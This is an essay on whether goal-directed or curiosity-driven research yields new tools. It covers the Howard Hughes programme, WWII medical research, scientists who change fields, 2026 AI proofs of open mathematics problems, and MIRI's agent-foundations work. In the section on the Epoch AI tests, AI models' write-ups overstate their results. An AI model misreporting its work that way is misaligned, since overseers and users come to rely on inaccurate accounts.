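| What the funder chooses | A project with results planned in advance | A person, who can change projects |
| Early failure | Puts renewal at risk | Matters little at the first review |
| If support ends | No set period of further support | Two more years of funding while the laboratory winds down |
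| Advice | Written comments of varying quality | Detailed criticism from leading scientists, and annual meetings |

Howard Hughes investigators are already outstanding when the institute appoints them, so comparing them with ordinary scientists would be meaningless. The economists had no list of the candidates who narrowly missed out, so they compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists in similar fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The prizes were small, and the winners still relied mainly on grants from NIH and other funders. After dropping people who had no good counterpart, the economists had 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They gave the most weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators in experience, funding and earlier successes, and compared how much each group's output changed.

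The appointment raised the number of papers investigators published by 39% and the number among the most cited 5% by 55%, and it nearly doubled the number among the most cited 1%. The investigators also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. They took up newer topics than the prize winners did, and the subjects of their later papers overlapped about 10% less with those of their earlier ones.

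The two groups published about equally well for the first three years after the appointments, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder who compared the groups at three years would have concluded that the freedom was a waste of money. In the models of search, the drawbacks of exploration also came before its benefits.

The panel that appointed the investigators may have been good at spotting people who were about to do something new. The investigators' extra failures are some evidence against this, because a panel that just picked rising stars should have got fewer failures. But as Azoulay and colleagues admit, the panel may instead have been good at spotting talented risk-takers. The investigators had generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. The blog Nintil calls the effect "huge" and perhaps too good to be true,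 and doubts that a scheme for a small elite would work for everyone else. Azoulay and colleagues also say they don't know how easily anyone could expand the scheme.

The institute gave its scientists more time, more money, better advice and permission to fail, all at once, and did not ask them to give up practical aims. So even if the whole effect is real, it is not the effect of detachment. Some of the investigators whom the economists interviewed used their freedom to start work on a different disease, and most scientists in both groups studied basic biology anyway. Capecchi had a definite tool in mind and knew what it would do, but he needed enough time to show that the reviewers were wrong about it. The study therefore supports long horizons and tolerance of failure, which an agency could also offer to people working on a pressing problem. The engineers on the Navaho missile had some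 of the same freedom.

### Medicine for an army

In the Second World War, the American government funded medical research through the Committee on Medical Research, part of Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development. The armed forces told the committee what problems they had, and it asked scientists for proposals. Panels of experts graded the proposals, as reviewers do now, but the committee's staff then managed the work closely. They arranged meetings, passed reports between laboratories, and added money to projects or ended them as results came in. They cared more about speed and relevance than about scientific value.

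*The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) collects the records of all 590 of the committee's contracts. The whole programme cost about $400 million in 2024 dollars, which is less than 1% of NIH's current annual budget and about as much as the United States spent in four hours of the war.

The committee's results during the war were mixed. When the war began, nobody could make enough penicillin to treat one patient, but by 1945 there was enough for all the Allied troops and for civilians. The committee had expected chemists to be the first to mass-produce the drug, by synthesising it, and invested heavily in this, but they failed. Companies succeeded by growing the mould in large tanks. The malaria programme examined more than 14,000 compounds to replace quinine, whose supply the Japanese had cut off, and struggled to find a good substitute in time. Soldiers mostly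 took atabrine, an existing drug that the committee's researchers showed how to use safely. Chloroquine, one of the compounds they studied, later transformed the treatment of malaria but came too late for the war.

The most useful results relied on earlier discoveries. Alexander Fleming had noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and a team at Oxford had shown by 1941 that the mould's product, penicillin, could treat infected people. The committee mostly got companies to cooperate and ran the trials. Bush could fairly call this spending scientific capital that others had saved. But in some subjects there was little earlier research to use. Gross and Sampat found essentially no papers on penicillin before the war and about 450 a year at the wartime peak. The people who developed the drug had to learn most of what they needed while they worked.

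NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (2025) illustrates the military benefit by comparing American soldiers' deaths from disease and injury. In the First World War, disease killed slightly more soldiers than injuries did. In the Second, it killed 7 for every 100 who died of injuries. The committee deserves only part of the credit, because the 1918 influenza pandemic made the earlier figure unusually high and doctors in the second war had sulfa drugs, which chemists had developed in the 1930s.

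### What remained when the war ended

To see what happened afterwards, Gross and Sampat sorted medical papers from 1930 to 1970 by subject and compared the subjects the committee had supported with those it had not. Supported subjects that were already well established grew quickly during the war, then slowly fell back, and had lost their advantage by 1970. The effect lasted in less developed subjects, such as antibiotics and steroids. Scientists were still publishing 50% to 100% more papers a year on these in 1970 than before the war, relative to unsupported subjects.

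In the long run, research in these newer subjects grew by 40% to 50% in basic science journals and by 25% to 30% in clinical ones, though the gap depends on how one classifies the journals. In the 1950s, companies also introduced one or two more new drugs a year in the types the committee had worked on than in other types. Pfizer had been a chemical company whose main product was citric acid, which it made by fermentation. It joined the penicillin project because of that skill, became the army's largest supplier of penicillin, and later became a leading developer of drugs.

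This programme seems to have produced more knowledge than it used. Bush would have expected the reverse, because in his account science starts with basic research and ends with applications. Gross and Sampat think this happened because military problems forced people to develop methods that other researchers could use later, such as ways to separate the parts of blood, screen soil for useful microbes and run large fermentation tanks. Even the failed attempt to synthesise penicillin helped chemists who succeeded in the 1950s. This agrees with Sarewitz, and with the historical cases in which a practical failure led people to a foundational question.

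Gross and Sampat tested the obvious alternative explanations. The less developed subjects had grown little before 1940, which suggests that the committee had not simply chosen subjects that were already growing. War might draw scientists to military medicine even without a committee, but the economists found little sign of this after the First World War, when the government had no such programme. The results also barely changed when they allowed for NIH grants after 1945, which might have kept the subjects going.

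Two doubts remain. First, the committee may have picked subjects that were ready to grow. Penicillin was an obvious prospect in 1941, and research on it would surely have expanded eventually without a war. Research on malaria drugs, by contrast, surged during the war and then died down. Second, scientists who took up antibiotics must have stopped working on something else. If a hundred of them left other subjects for penicillin, the gap between supported and unsupported subjects would widen even though the total amount of research stayed the same. The drugs that followed make it unlikely that this shift explains everything, but it could explain a good part of the difference in papers.

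The same two economists studied the rest of Bush's office, which also paid for radar, rockets and early computing. In *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat (2020) report that at the height of the war the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents. They compared patenting in each technology in each county. The county-technology pairs with the most wartime research had followed the same trend as the others before the war, but by 1970 their inventors were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the radar work was concentrated, electronics patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell nearly to their old level, and by 1960 had risen to ten times that level.

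Cold War spending is an obvious alternative explanation, since the government kept buying electronics for decades. Gross and Sampat found that continued federal money helped but was not necessary. New companies moved in or started up near the wartime laboratories, and inventors benefited from being close to one another. Any large, sudden investment in a promising technology might therefore have done as well, even without a military purpose.

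None of these studies compares directed research with free research on equal terms. Before the war, the government paid for hardly any research outside agriculture, so Gross and Sampat compared a directed programme with almost nothing. The Howard Hughes study compares very free scientists with somewhat less free ones, all of whom had money. Both programmes may have worked well, but ranking them would require a government to give the same sum to similar scientists in the same fields, tell half of them what to work on, and wait 25 years. After 1945 NIH took over about forty of the committee's contracts and its system of expert review, but let scientists propose their own topics. It therefore inherited subjects that the wartime managers had built up, so its later successes are not due purely to free choice.

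In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2020) warn against applying the war's lessons too widely. Leading scientists agreed to work on other people's problems because they wanted to win, and the army was certain to use anything that worked. A government managing research on back pain, for example, could not count on either.

### From the war to the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments again had to fund research quickly. In *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, Gross and Sampat (2021) describe some of the choices governments face in a crisis, such as whether officials or scientists should set the priorities and whether to concentrate the money or spread it out. Like the wartime committee, the American vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, had a fixed problem to solve and money for manufacturing as well as research.

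Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first RNA vaccine against it that December. The vaccine's developers worked quickly, but they already had the most important tools. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had reported that changing one of RNA's building blocks kept it from causing harmful inflammation. By 2017, researchers studying the related coronavirus that causes MERS had learned how to hold its spike protein in the shape a vaccine needs.

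As with penicillin, a crisis programme could move fast because it built on earlier research. But the earlier researchers had practical aims. Karikó hoped to use RNA in treatments, Weissman wanted a vaccine against HIV, and the MERS researchers were trying to stop another epidemic. They had worked for years on problems that were not yet urgent to most people. So the case strongly supports doing research before a crisis, but it doesn't particularly support doing research without a use in mind.

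### The cost of changing direction

In 2020, thousands of scientists with no background in coronaviruses also set aside their own work to help with the pandemic. Their experience is directly relevant to the advice claim, because stepping back from a problem also requires changing direction.

Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues studied such moves in *Nature* in 2025. They used about 26 million papers, along with a large set of patents. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with the journals the same author had cited in the previous few years, and gave the move a score between 0 and 1. Suppose that half of a scientist's earlier references were to journal A and half to journal B, and that the references in her new paper are split equally between A and C. The overlap, which they measured by a standard formula called cosine similarity, is

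(½ × ½) / (√½ × √½) = 0.5

so the size of her *pivot* is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If she cited exactly the same mix as before, it would be 0, and if she cited none of her old journals, it would be 1.

They then found that 7.4% of papers with the smallest pivots were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with only 2.2% of those with the largest. They called this difference the *pivot penalty*. They found it in nearly every field and in patents, and reported that it had grown over the past fifty years.

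The pivot penalty is a bigger problem for the advice claim than the pattern among the risky companies that Denrell studied, which had more failures but also more great successes. Scientists who moved far were less likely to write a highly cited paper, so by this measure they did worse on average and had no better chance of a great success.

Scientists may change subjects because their old work is going badly, so Hill and colleagues looked at those whom outside events had pushed to move. Some had relied on a paper that its journal later retracted, and they too did worse when they moved further away. The pandemic also drew scientists from almost every field to write about COVID-19, many of them far from their usual subjects. Papers about the disease got far more citations than usual because so many people were reading about it. But among these papers, those by scientists who had moved furthest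 from their earlier work were still the least likely to be highly cited.

The penalty applies in both directions, to a physicist who leaves her equations to model an epidemic and to an engineer who leaves a rocket engine to study turbulence. It is therefore a reason to stay in the field where one's skills are, whether foundational or applied. It also suggests that a government can't quickly create experts by announcing a pressing problem, and would do better to have people already at work in many fields.

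The measure may exaggerate how much changing fields hurts a scientist's work. Specialists are more likely to read and cite people they know, so a newcomer's good paper could get fewer citations than it deserves. Hill and colleagues also scored individual papers, and a scientist's first paper in a new field is likely to be her weakest. Someone who spends ten years learning a subject and then brings something useful back might score well only on her later papers.

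The Howard Hughes investigators also changed topics and benefited from it. But their moves were fairly modest, since their new work overlapped in subject with their earlier work only about 10% less than similar scientists' did. They also had several years of secure funding to learn. The COVID-19 researchers often moved much further and had only a few months. The two studies measured different things in different people, so they can't show whether distance or haste did more harm. A scientist who wants to step back can address both by choosing a question close enough to use what she already knows and arranging enough time before anyone expects results.

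## AI systems set to work on open problems

A scientist who moves to a distant subject has to learn it first, which is probably one reason for the pivot penalty. A language model trained on the literature of every field has less to learn, and it can draw on any field while working on a single problem. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies used such models to work on famous open problems in mathematics. The results test the premise that anyone trying to solve a fixed problem will build only from existing tools. If that were strictly true, the models would have failed on every problem that needed new tools.

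### Four thousand stated problems

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

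According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems on which it made progress, and solved special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems it was given. The paper very roughly estimates that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each failed attempt cost as much, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 problems.

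Hindsight and TRACES had no such success rate because they left out the failures. But the cost per problem doesn't include training the model or the work of the mathematicians whose writing it was trained on.

These problems also differ from an unstable rocket engine because hardly any had an intended practical use and none had a deadline. The model was working on set problems, but most of them came from people who wanted to understand something. The results can therefore show whether a fixed target prevents new tools from appearing, but not whether a practical aim does.

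### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that a certain kind of puzzle is extremely hard. In one version, each dot in a network must be given one of three colours. Each link between dots has a rule that fixes the colour at one end given the colour at the other, such as "red goes with blue, blue with green, green with red". If some colouring obeys every rule, you can find it easily by colouring one dot and following the rules outwards, trying another colour for the first dot if you reach a contradiction.

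If even the best colouring breaks 1% of the rules, and the broken rules are scattered at random, a chain of 100 links has only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of avoiding them all. When a chain does include one, you can't tell which link it is. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, finding a colouring that obeys even 1% of the rules is NP-hard in networks where some colouring obeys 99%. "NP-hard" means at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody has a fast method. If he was right, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is also NP-hard for many practical optimisation problems.

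Researchers usually approach such questions with an error-correcting code. They write each possible colour as a long string of bits, so that someone can catch most attempts to cheat by reading only a few of them. In the *long code*, a puzzle with ten colours needs strings of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 bits, one bit for each possible list of ten 0s and 1s. The string for the third colour records the third entry of each list. A *noise test* picks two lists that differ in a few places and checks whether the recorded bits agree. In a genuine string for the third colour, they nearly always do, because the differences rarely fall on the third entry.

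OpenAI's model proved the conjecture, and the proof comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, read it the day it came out. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her text messages about it in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She called the construction recursive and said it was neither the long code nor its more compact relative, the short code.

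So the general plan of using a code with a noise test already existed, but the code was new. Moshkovitz also complained that the paper doesn't explain why it can use earlier work despite known impossibility results, and she thought there might still be a proof using a more natural code. These were one expert's impressions after one evening, but few people were better placed to recognise a familiar tool.

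Mathematicians working on the same problem had also been making new tools. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) recounts that Dor Minzer of MIT began to get messages about a rumoured AI proof on 11 September. He and two doctoral students had recently proved a weaker relative of the conjecture, the 4-to-1 games conjecture, and they rushed out a 95-page manuscript three days later. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), they too had constructed a new error-correcting code, after Minzer had spent seven years on questions around the conjecture. Their result implies that even when a network can be coloured with three colours, finding a valid colouring is NP-hard if you allow any fixed number of extra colours.

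### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly ½. These zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from a smooth prediction. There are about 279 trillion primes below 10¹⁶. If the hypothesis is true, the prediction for that range can be wrong by only about the square root of 10¹⁶, or 100 million.

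In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a staff member had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it drew on decades of earlier research to raise the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. In October, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This limits the error in estimating the number of primes below 10¹⁶ to roughly 100 trillion, a million times more than the hypothesis would guarantee, but nobody had previously excluded a whole strip of the region where zeros might lie. Leech and colleagues thought little in the proof was original. It contains a new sieve, a device for sifting whole numbers, but the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

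On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, having found the proof with Claude. He says it derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for the simpler, related problem of counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov built a polynomial that vanishes several times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes ten times at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

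Mathematicians show that a polynomial vanishes ten times at a point by differentiating it, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge therefore knew quite precisely that he needed a substitute for repeated vanishing that would work for ordinary primes. The proof uses *theta lifts*, a known way of turning a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Each lift stands in for one repetition. The proof chains together about √*X* lifts to handle the primes up to *X*, or about 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge credits Claude with the length of the chain, which he found astonishing.

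*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that derive the theorem from it. Besides theta lifts, the estimate uses two established parts of number theory, Galois representations and bounds of a type that comes from Iwasawa theory. Most of the parts already existed, and the new idea was to use a very long chain of them in place of something else.

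Alpöge did something close to what Dewey recommended. As a student he planned to work on the hypothesis decades later, and with that goal in mind he tried to learn every tool that he might one day recognise in it. But he had never mastered one of the branches of mathematics that the proof needed, and Claude supplied that part. He also says he recognised Stepanov's argument, without the repeated vanishing, in an earlier proof by OpenAI's model.

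### New mathematics or new connections

Before the proof, many people expected the Riemann hypothesis to need a deep new insight. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao thought such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas of mathematics. Zador reports that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics, so a new connection between areas fits it better.

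Zador, who isn't a mathematician, had a program sort the steps of five proofs into 35 fields. The steps of the Riemann proof were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps joined two different fields. Both figures were higher than for OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow or for any of the three human proofs, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But the program sorted the steps by file name. Some of the breadth may also come from parts that the proof didn't need, because the original had about 17 million lines and within five days there was a version with 76,000.

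Other AI results show a similar reach. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how ChatGPT proved another Erdős conjecture for a 23-year-old with no advanced training. ChatGPT used a method that no human had thought of, and experts believe it may have further uses.

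The history of one October result supports the premise that people can't specify the missing tool. One version of Hilbert's tenth problem asks whether any algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues explain that the question stayed open because nobody could pick out the whole numbers among the fractions with a formula of the right kind. Mathematicians had in effect named that formula as the missing tool, but the model's proof doesn't use it and relies instead on two other new results from the same release. The usual intermediate goal seems to have been a dead end close to a solution, though the model found the way around it while still working on the problem.

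Any list of the earlier work used in these proofs is provisional. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, warn that OpenAI's write-ups can be hard to understand and can have incomplete citations, and they have invited other mathematicians to help revise them. The Riemann proof was released only as computer code. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the published results it uses but assumes thirteen statements from the proof. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but leaves out the main arithmetic bound. That bound is the most likely place for new ideas and the part people understand least.

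In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, blogging as Persiflage (2026), borrows his colleague Daniel Litt's image of Alpöge finding a book that contains a proof in a library of all possible books and taking it off the shelf, so that everyone can now try to read it. (Calegari later agreed with a reader that this gives Alpöge too little credit.) Human researchers can hardly use a construction that nobody understands yet. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the clever ideas in OpenAI's papers could do many new things with them. Until mathematicians understand those ideas, they may be useful mainly to other AI systems.

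### Tests with no theorem to prove

AI systems did much worse when researchers asked them to invent a method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI systems that was as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave AI agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

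A theorem specifies exactly what would count as an answer, and a program like Lean can check a complete formal proof without relying on anyone's opinion. A training method has to be tested in experiments, which cost money and whose results vary by chance. To use invented numbers, if a useless method doesn't change a test score on average, but single runs typically vary by two points either way, the best of ten runs will show a gain of about three points. Someone who reports only that run overstates the result, perhaps without meaning to. With open-ended questions, the researcher must also decide what is worth finding out, and the people who judge the work may disagree.

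The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, suggested that OpenAI's system might be only a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where computers can check the answers. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that the company had revealed too little for anyone to tell. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, drew a much more alarming conclusion from the Riemann proof. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his view that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Marcus and Yudkowsky disagree about how far the methods will spread, but both emphasize testing. Epoch's task also had a test, though a slow and noisy one, and the models still fell far short.

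Kirgis and colleagues' two rejections are weak evidence that AI systems can prove theorems but can't invent methods. OpenAI's model made no progress on about 91% of its problems, and a system with the same 9% chance on each of two research questions would fail at both 82% of the time. The systems also differed, since the mathematical results came from a model that OpenAI had not released.

Epoch's comparison also suffers from survivorship bias, because its standard was a human method that had worked. Most people who try to improve the training of AI systems presumably fail, so a fairer standard would be what other researchers could do with the same budget if they hadn't seen the method either. Two newer models that already knew about the method did better but still did not fully solve the task, which suggests that the low scores reflect more than a failure to come up with the method.

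### Two ways to read the proofs

On one reading, the proofs show that research aimed at a fixed goal can produce new tools. The Unique Games code is the clearest case, and Minzer's group did the same without an AI system. A defender of the premise might answer that each new construction recombines known mathematics. But by that standard, so do most products of detached inquiry, and the premise no longer gives a reason to prefer either kind of research. The premise is false as a strict rule about people or machines that aim at a target.

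The other reading is that people had done the hard part before the models started. Somebody had already stated each problem precisely, and generations of mathematicians had built the surrounding theory. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis turned a broad question about quantum computers into a narrow one about polynomials. They wanted to know whether quantum computers could have a very large advantage on typical inputs rather than specially arranged ones, and they proved that the answer would be no for a broad class of yes-or-no questions if a certain statement about polynomials held. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports that an AI system has now proved that statement.

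Near-simultaneous discoveries also suggest that some problems were ready to be solved. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that a quantity called the permanent is much harder to compute than the determinant, a closely related quantity. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two results, which set different lower limits on the number of steps needed, so it is unlikely that one proof was copied from the other. If two groups can solve a problem from the late 1970s on the same day, either the existing mathematics was nearly sufficient or both systems had become good enough to supply what was missing.

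The literature behind these proofs came partly from practical work. Number theory came mostly from detached inquiry, but Richard Hamming devised his error-correcting codes at Bell Labs because he was tired of a computer that stopped whenever it made a mistake. OpenAI's model also solved several problems about percolation, the study of how fluids spread through a porous material, which began in the 1950s partly with work on gas masks for coal miners. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who spent years failing to solve such problems, alludes in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (2026) to the role of an inequality that he helped to prove.

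Both readings could be right, because the first is about whether a target stops people from making something new and the second is about where their materials came from. The proofs are strong evidence on the first question. They are harder to interpret on the second because, as with the tracing studies, it is unclear how far back to look.

Researchers could get better evidence from experiments. They could train a model on mathematics that excludes theta lifts and everything that depends on them, then set it to work on the Riemann hypothesis. If it invented a substitute, the earlier work was helpful but not necessary. They could also give a model only the broad question that Aaronson and Ambainis began with, and see whether it arrived at their conjecture or something as useful. Over the next few years, mathematicians will find out whether the Unique Games code solves other problems, which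 would make it a general tool.

In the most direct test, researchers would give half the copies of a model a list of problems to solve, and tell the other half to develop whatever mathematics seemed most interesting. Fresh copies would then receive one group's notes and try both the listed problems and a second list that no copy had seen. This would be a larger version of the experiment with the tank of sea creatures, except that the second group would not be confined to a fixed setting. Researchers can't run this test on human mathematicians, because they can't make copies of one who all start with the same knowledge.

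## The dispute over foundational theory in AI alignment

*AI alignment* is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Nobody has stated this problem as precisely as mathematicians have stated the Riemann hypothesis. Some researchers think that making advanced AI safe will take new basic concepts. Others expect to learn more from experiments on the kinds of systems that companies are already building.

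The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, did the most to develop the first view. From 2013 it focused on *agent foundations*, the search for a mathematical theory of goal-directed systems as groundwork for alignment. For example, its researchers asked how a system should reason about a world that contains the system itself, and how it could trust a successor it had designed.

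MIRI asked these foundational questions because it feared that advanced AI would kill everyone. The work therefore belongs with Pasteur's in Stokes's grid, as basic research with a practical aim. Flexner's defence of pure curiosity has little bearing on the dispute, because both sides have the same practical goal. They disagree about how far research should move away from existing systems to reach it.

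### The rocket analogy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, defended its approach in "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (2018), a dialogue on MIRI's website. It is set in a world with aeroplanes and cannons but no calculus or Newtonian physics. Alfonso thinks a pilot can reach the Moon by pointing a craft at it and steering. Beth, who works at the "Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute", replies that nobody knows what path a rocket would have to take, and that steering fins may stop working at high enough altitudes.

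Beth's institute studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but says anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

Newton's physics makes it easy to work out how a cannonball could orbit the Earth, which nobody would learn by improving aeroplanes. A cannonball falls about 4.9 metres in its first second, and the Earth's surface curves away by the same amount over about 7.9 kilometres. Without air, a ball fired horizontally at 7.9 kilometres a second would therefore never get any closer to the ground.

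The main parts of the dialogue correspond to parts of the alignment problem as MIRI saw it:

| In the dialogue | In AI alignment |
|---|---|
| A cannonball that keeps returning to its starting point | An AI that designs successors with the same goals as its own |
| Describing a curve by adding up ever smaller straight steps | Reasoning about mathematical facts that one has not had time to work out |
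| Fins that stop working above the atmosphere | Safety methods that stop working on much more capable systems |

In an earlier essay, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, MIRI said it was not thinking of a specific AI system that would fail for lack of such a theory. Beth likewise doesn't expect a pilot to crash because he can't add up small steps fast enough. She thinks people who lack calculus are too confused to design the mission.

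The real Moon programme only partly supports Beth. NASA planned its trajectories with Newton's theory, but it stabilised the F-1 engine without a theory of combustion. Alignment may turn out to resemble either problem, but the analogy assumes that it resembles trajectory planning.

Rocket engineers could also miss and try again. The Soviet probe Luna 1 passed about 6,000 kilometres from the Moon in January 1959, and Luna 2 hit it that September. Yudkowsky believes that a sufficiently powerful AI with the wrong goals would leave nobody alive to try again. If he is right, people can't rely on trial and error at the stage that matters most. But he doesn't argue for this belief in the dialogue, and someone who rejects it has much less reason to put theory first.

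Newton also had about a century of accurate observations of the planets, whereas nobody has observed an AI far more intelligent than people. The dialogue is persuasive partly because the reader already knows that Beth is right. A nineteenth-century physicist searching for the ether, the medium through which light supposedly travelled, could have defended his research in much the same words.

Even if the rocket analogy is sound, it doesn't establish how much foundational theory is missing. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* moves the story back to 1400, when people would have had to invent systematic science before they could make much progress on rockets.

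### Probabilities for unproved statements

Logical induction is probably the best-known result of the agent foundations programme. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory has no answer, because it requires anyone certain of some facts to be certain of everything that follows from them. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, for example, an ideal reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before working it out. No real person or computer can meet this standard, and an AI that tries to predict what a program will do, or what it will itself conclude, is constantly uncertain about statements it has not yet proved or refuted.

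Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so at a probability of 50%, anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents. A slow but reliable process proves theorems one after another. Each trader is a computer program whose time to choose its trades on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss.

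Suppose no fast method can predict the later digits of π, but the reasoner keeps pricing shares in statements of the form "the *n*th digit is a 7" at 15 cents. A trader can sell one share in each statement. About one in ten pays out $1, so the trader gains an average of 5 cents a share, or about $50 on 1,000 shares, and there is no limit to how much it can make. A logical inductor's prices for these shares must therefore approach 10 cents. For a similar reason, the price of a single statement must eventually settle. If it swung between 40 and 60 cents for ever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60, making 20 cents each time.

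The paper proves that an algorithm can meet this standard. Each day it combines the trades of a growing list of traders, with a cap on each trader's losses, and looks for prices at which the combination can gain almost nothing, whatever the truth turns out to be. Such prices exist because the rules require each trader to change its orders smoothly as prices change. If the combination buys at one price and sells at another, there must be a price in between at which it does neither.

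This was a real advance on an old problem. In a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that a good reasoner of this kind should have. They designed the algorithm to have only two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and then proved that the other ten follow.

But Garrabrant and colleagues also write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". The algorithm wastes computing power and does not choose which questions to work on. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with only weak bounds on how long that takes. The researchers compare it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction from the 1960s, which no computer can carry out exactly. Solomonoff's basic method, combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones, is now common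 in machine learning, but that does not show that engineers got it from him, and they might easily have thought of it without his theory.

So far, other theorists have used logical induction the most. In 2023, for example, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer adapted a similar idea to choosing actions. There is no public evidence that an AI company has used logical induction to make a system safer.

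The paper's first example of an unproved statement supported by evidence is the Riemann hypothesis. Ten years later Claude helped prove it, and nothing published about the proof suggests that logical induction played a part. People can evidently build a system that handles mathematical uncertainty well without a theory of such uncertainty, much as Newcomen built a steam engine without Carnot's theory of heat engines. But Garrabrant and colleagues mainly wanted a standard that would help scientists design reliable systems, and no one can tell from a successful proof how Claude will reason about other things.

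### Gliders and the Moon

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, defends theory differently in *The Plan* (2021). He thinks the field lacks the right "frames". Engineers launching a satellite know which questions to ask, which approximations work, what they can ignore and how to divide up the job. Wentworth thinks alignment researchers don't know any of these things well enough for their answers to carry over to new kinds of AI.

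He argues that without that knowledge, researchers can keep improving some measure of alignment without getting closer to the goal, just as extending the range of gliders will never get anyone to the Moon. He criticizes the use of *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks on today's systems where people take success as evidence of progress on the real goal. A robot can be misled in the same way if it judges its progress through a maze by its distance from the exit.

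Wentworth sees a place for engineering in theoretical work. He says that failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first good understanding of semiconductors, which is roughly what happened at Bell Labs. He wants to build a "thermometer" that could detect a concept such as "tree" inside any trained network. To build it, he would have to work out what a concept is, and the device would be useful even if the rest of his plan failed.

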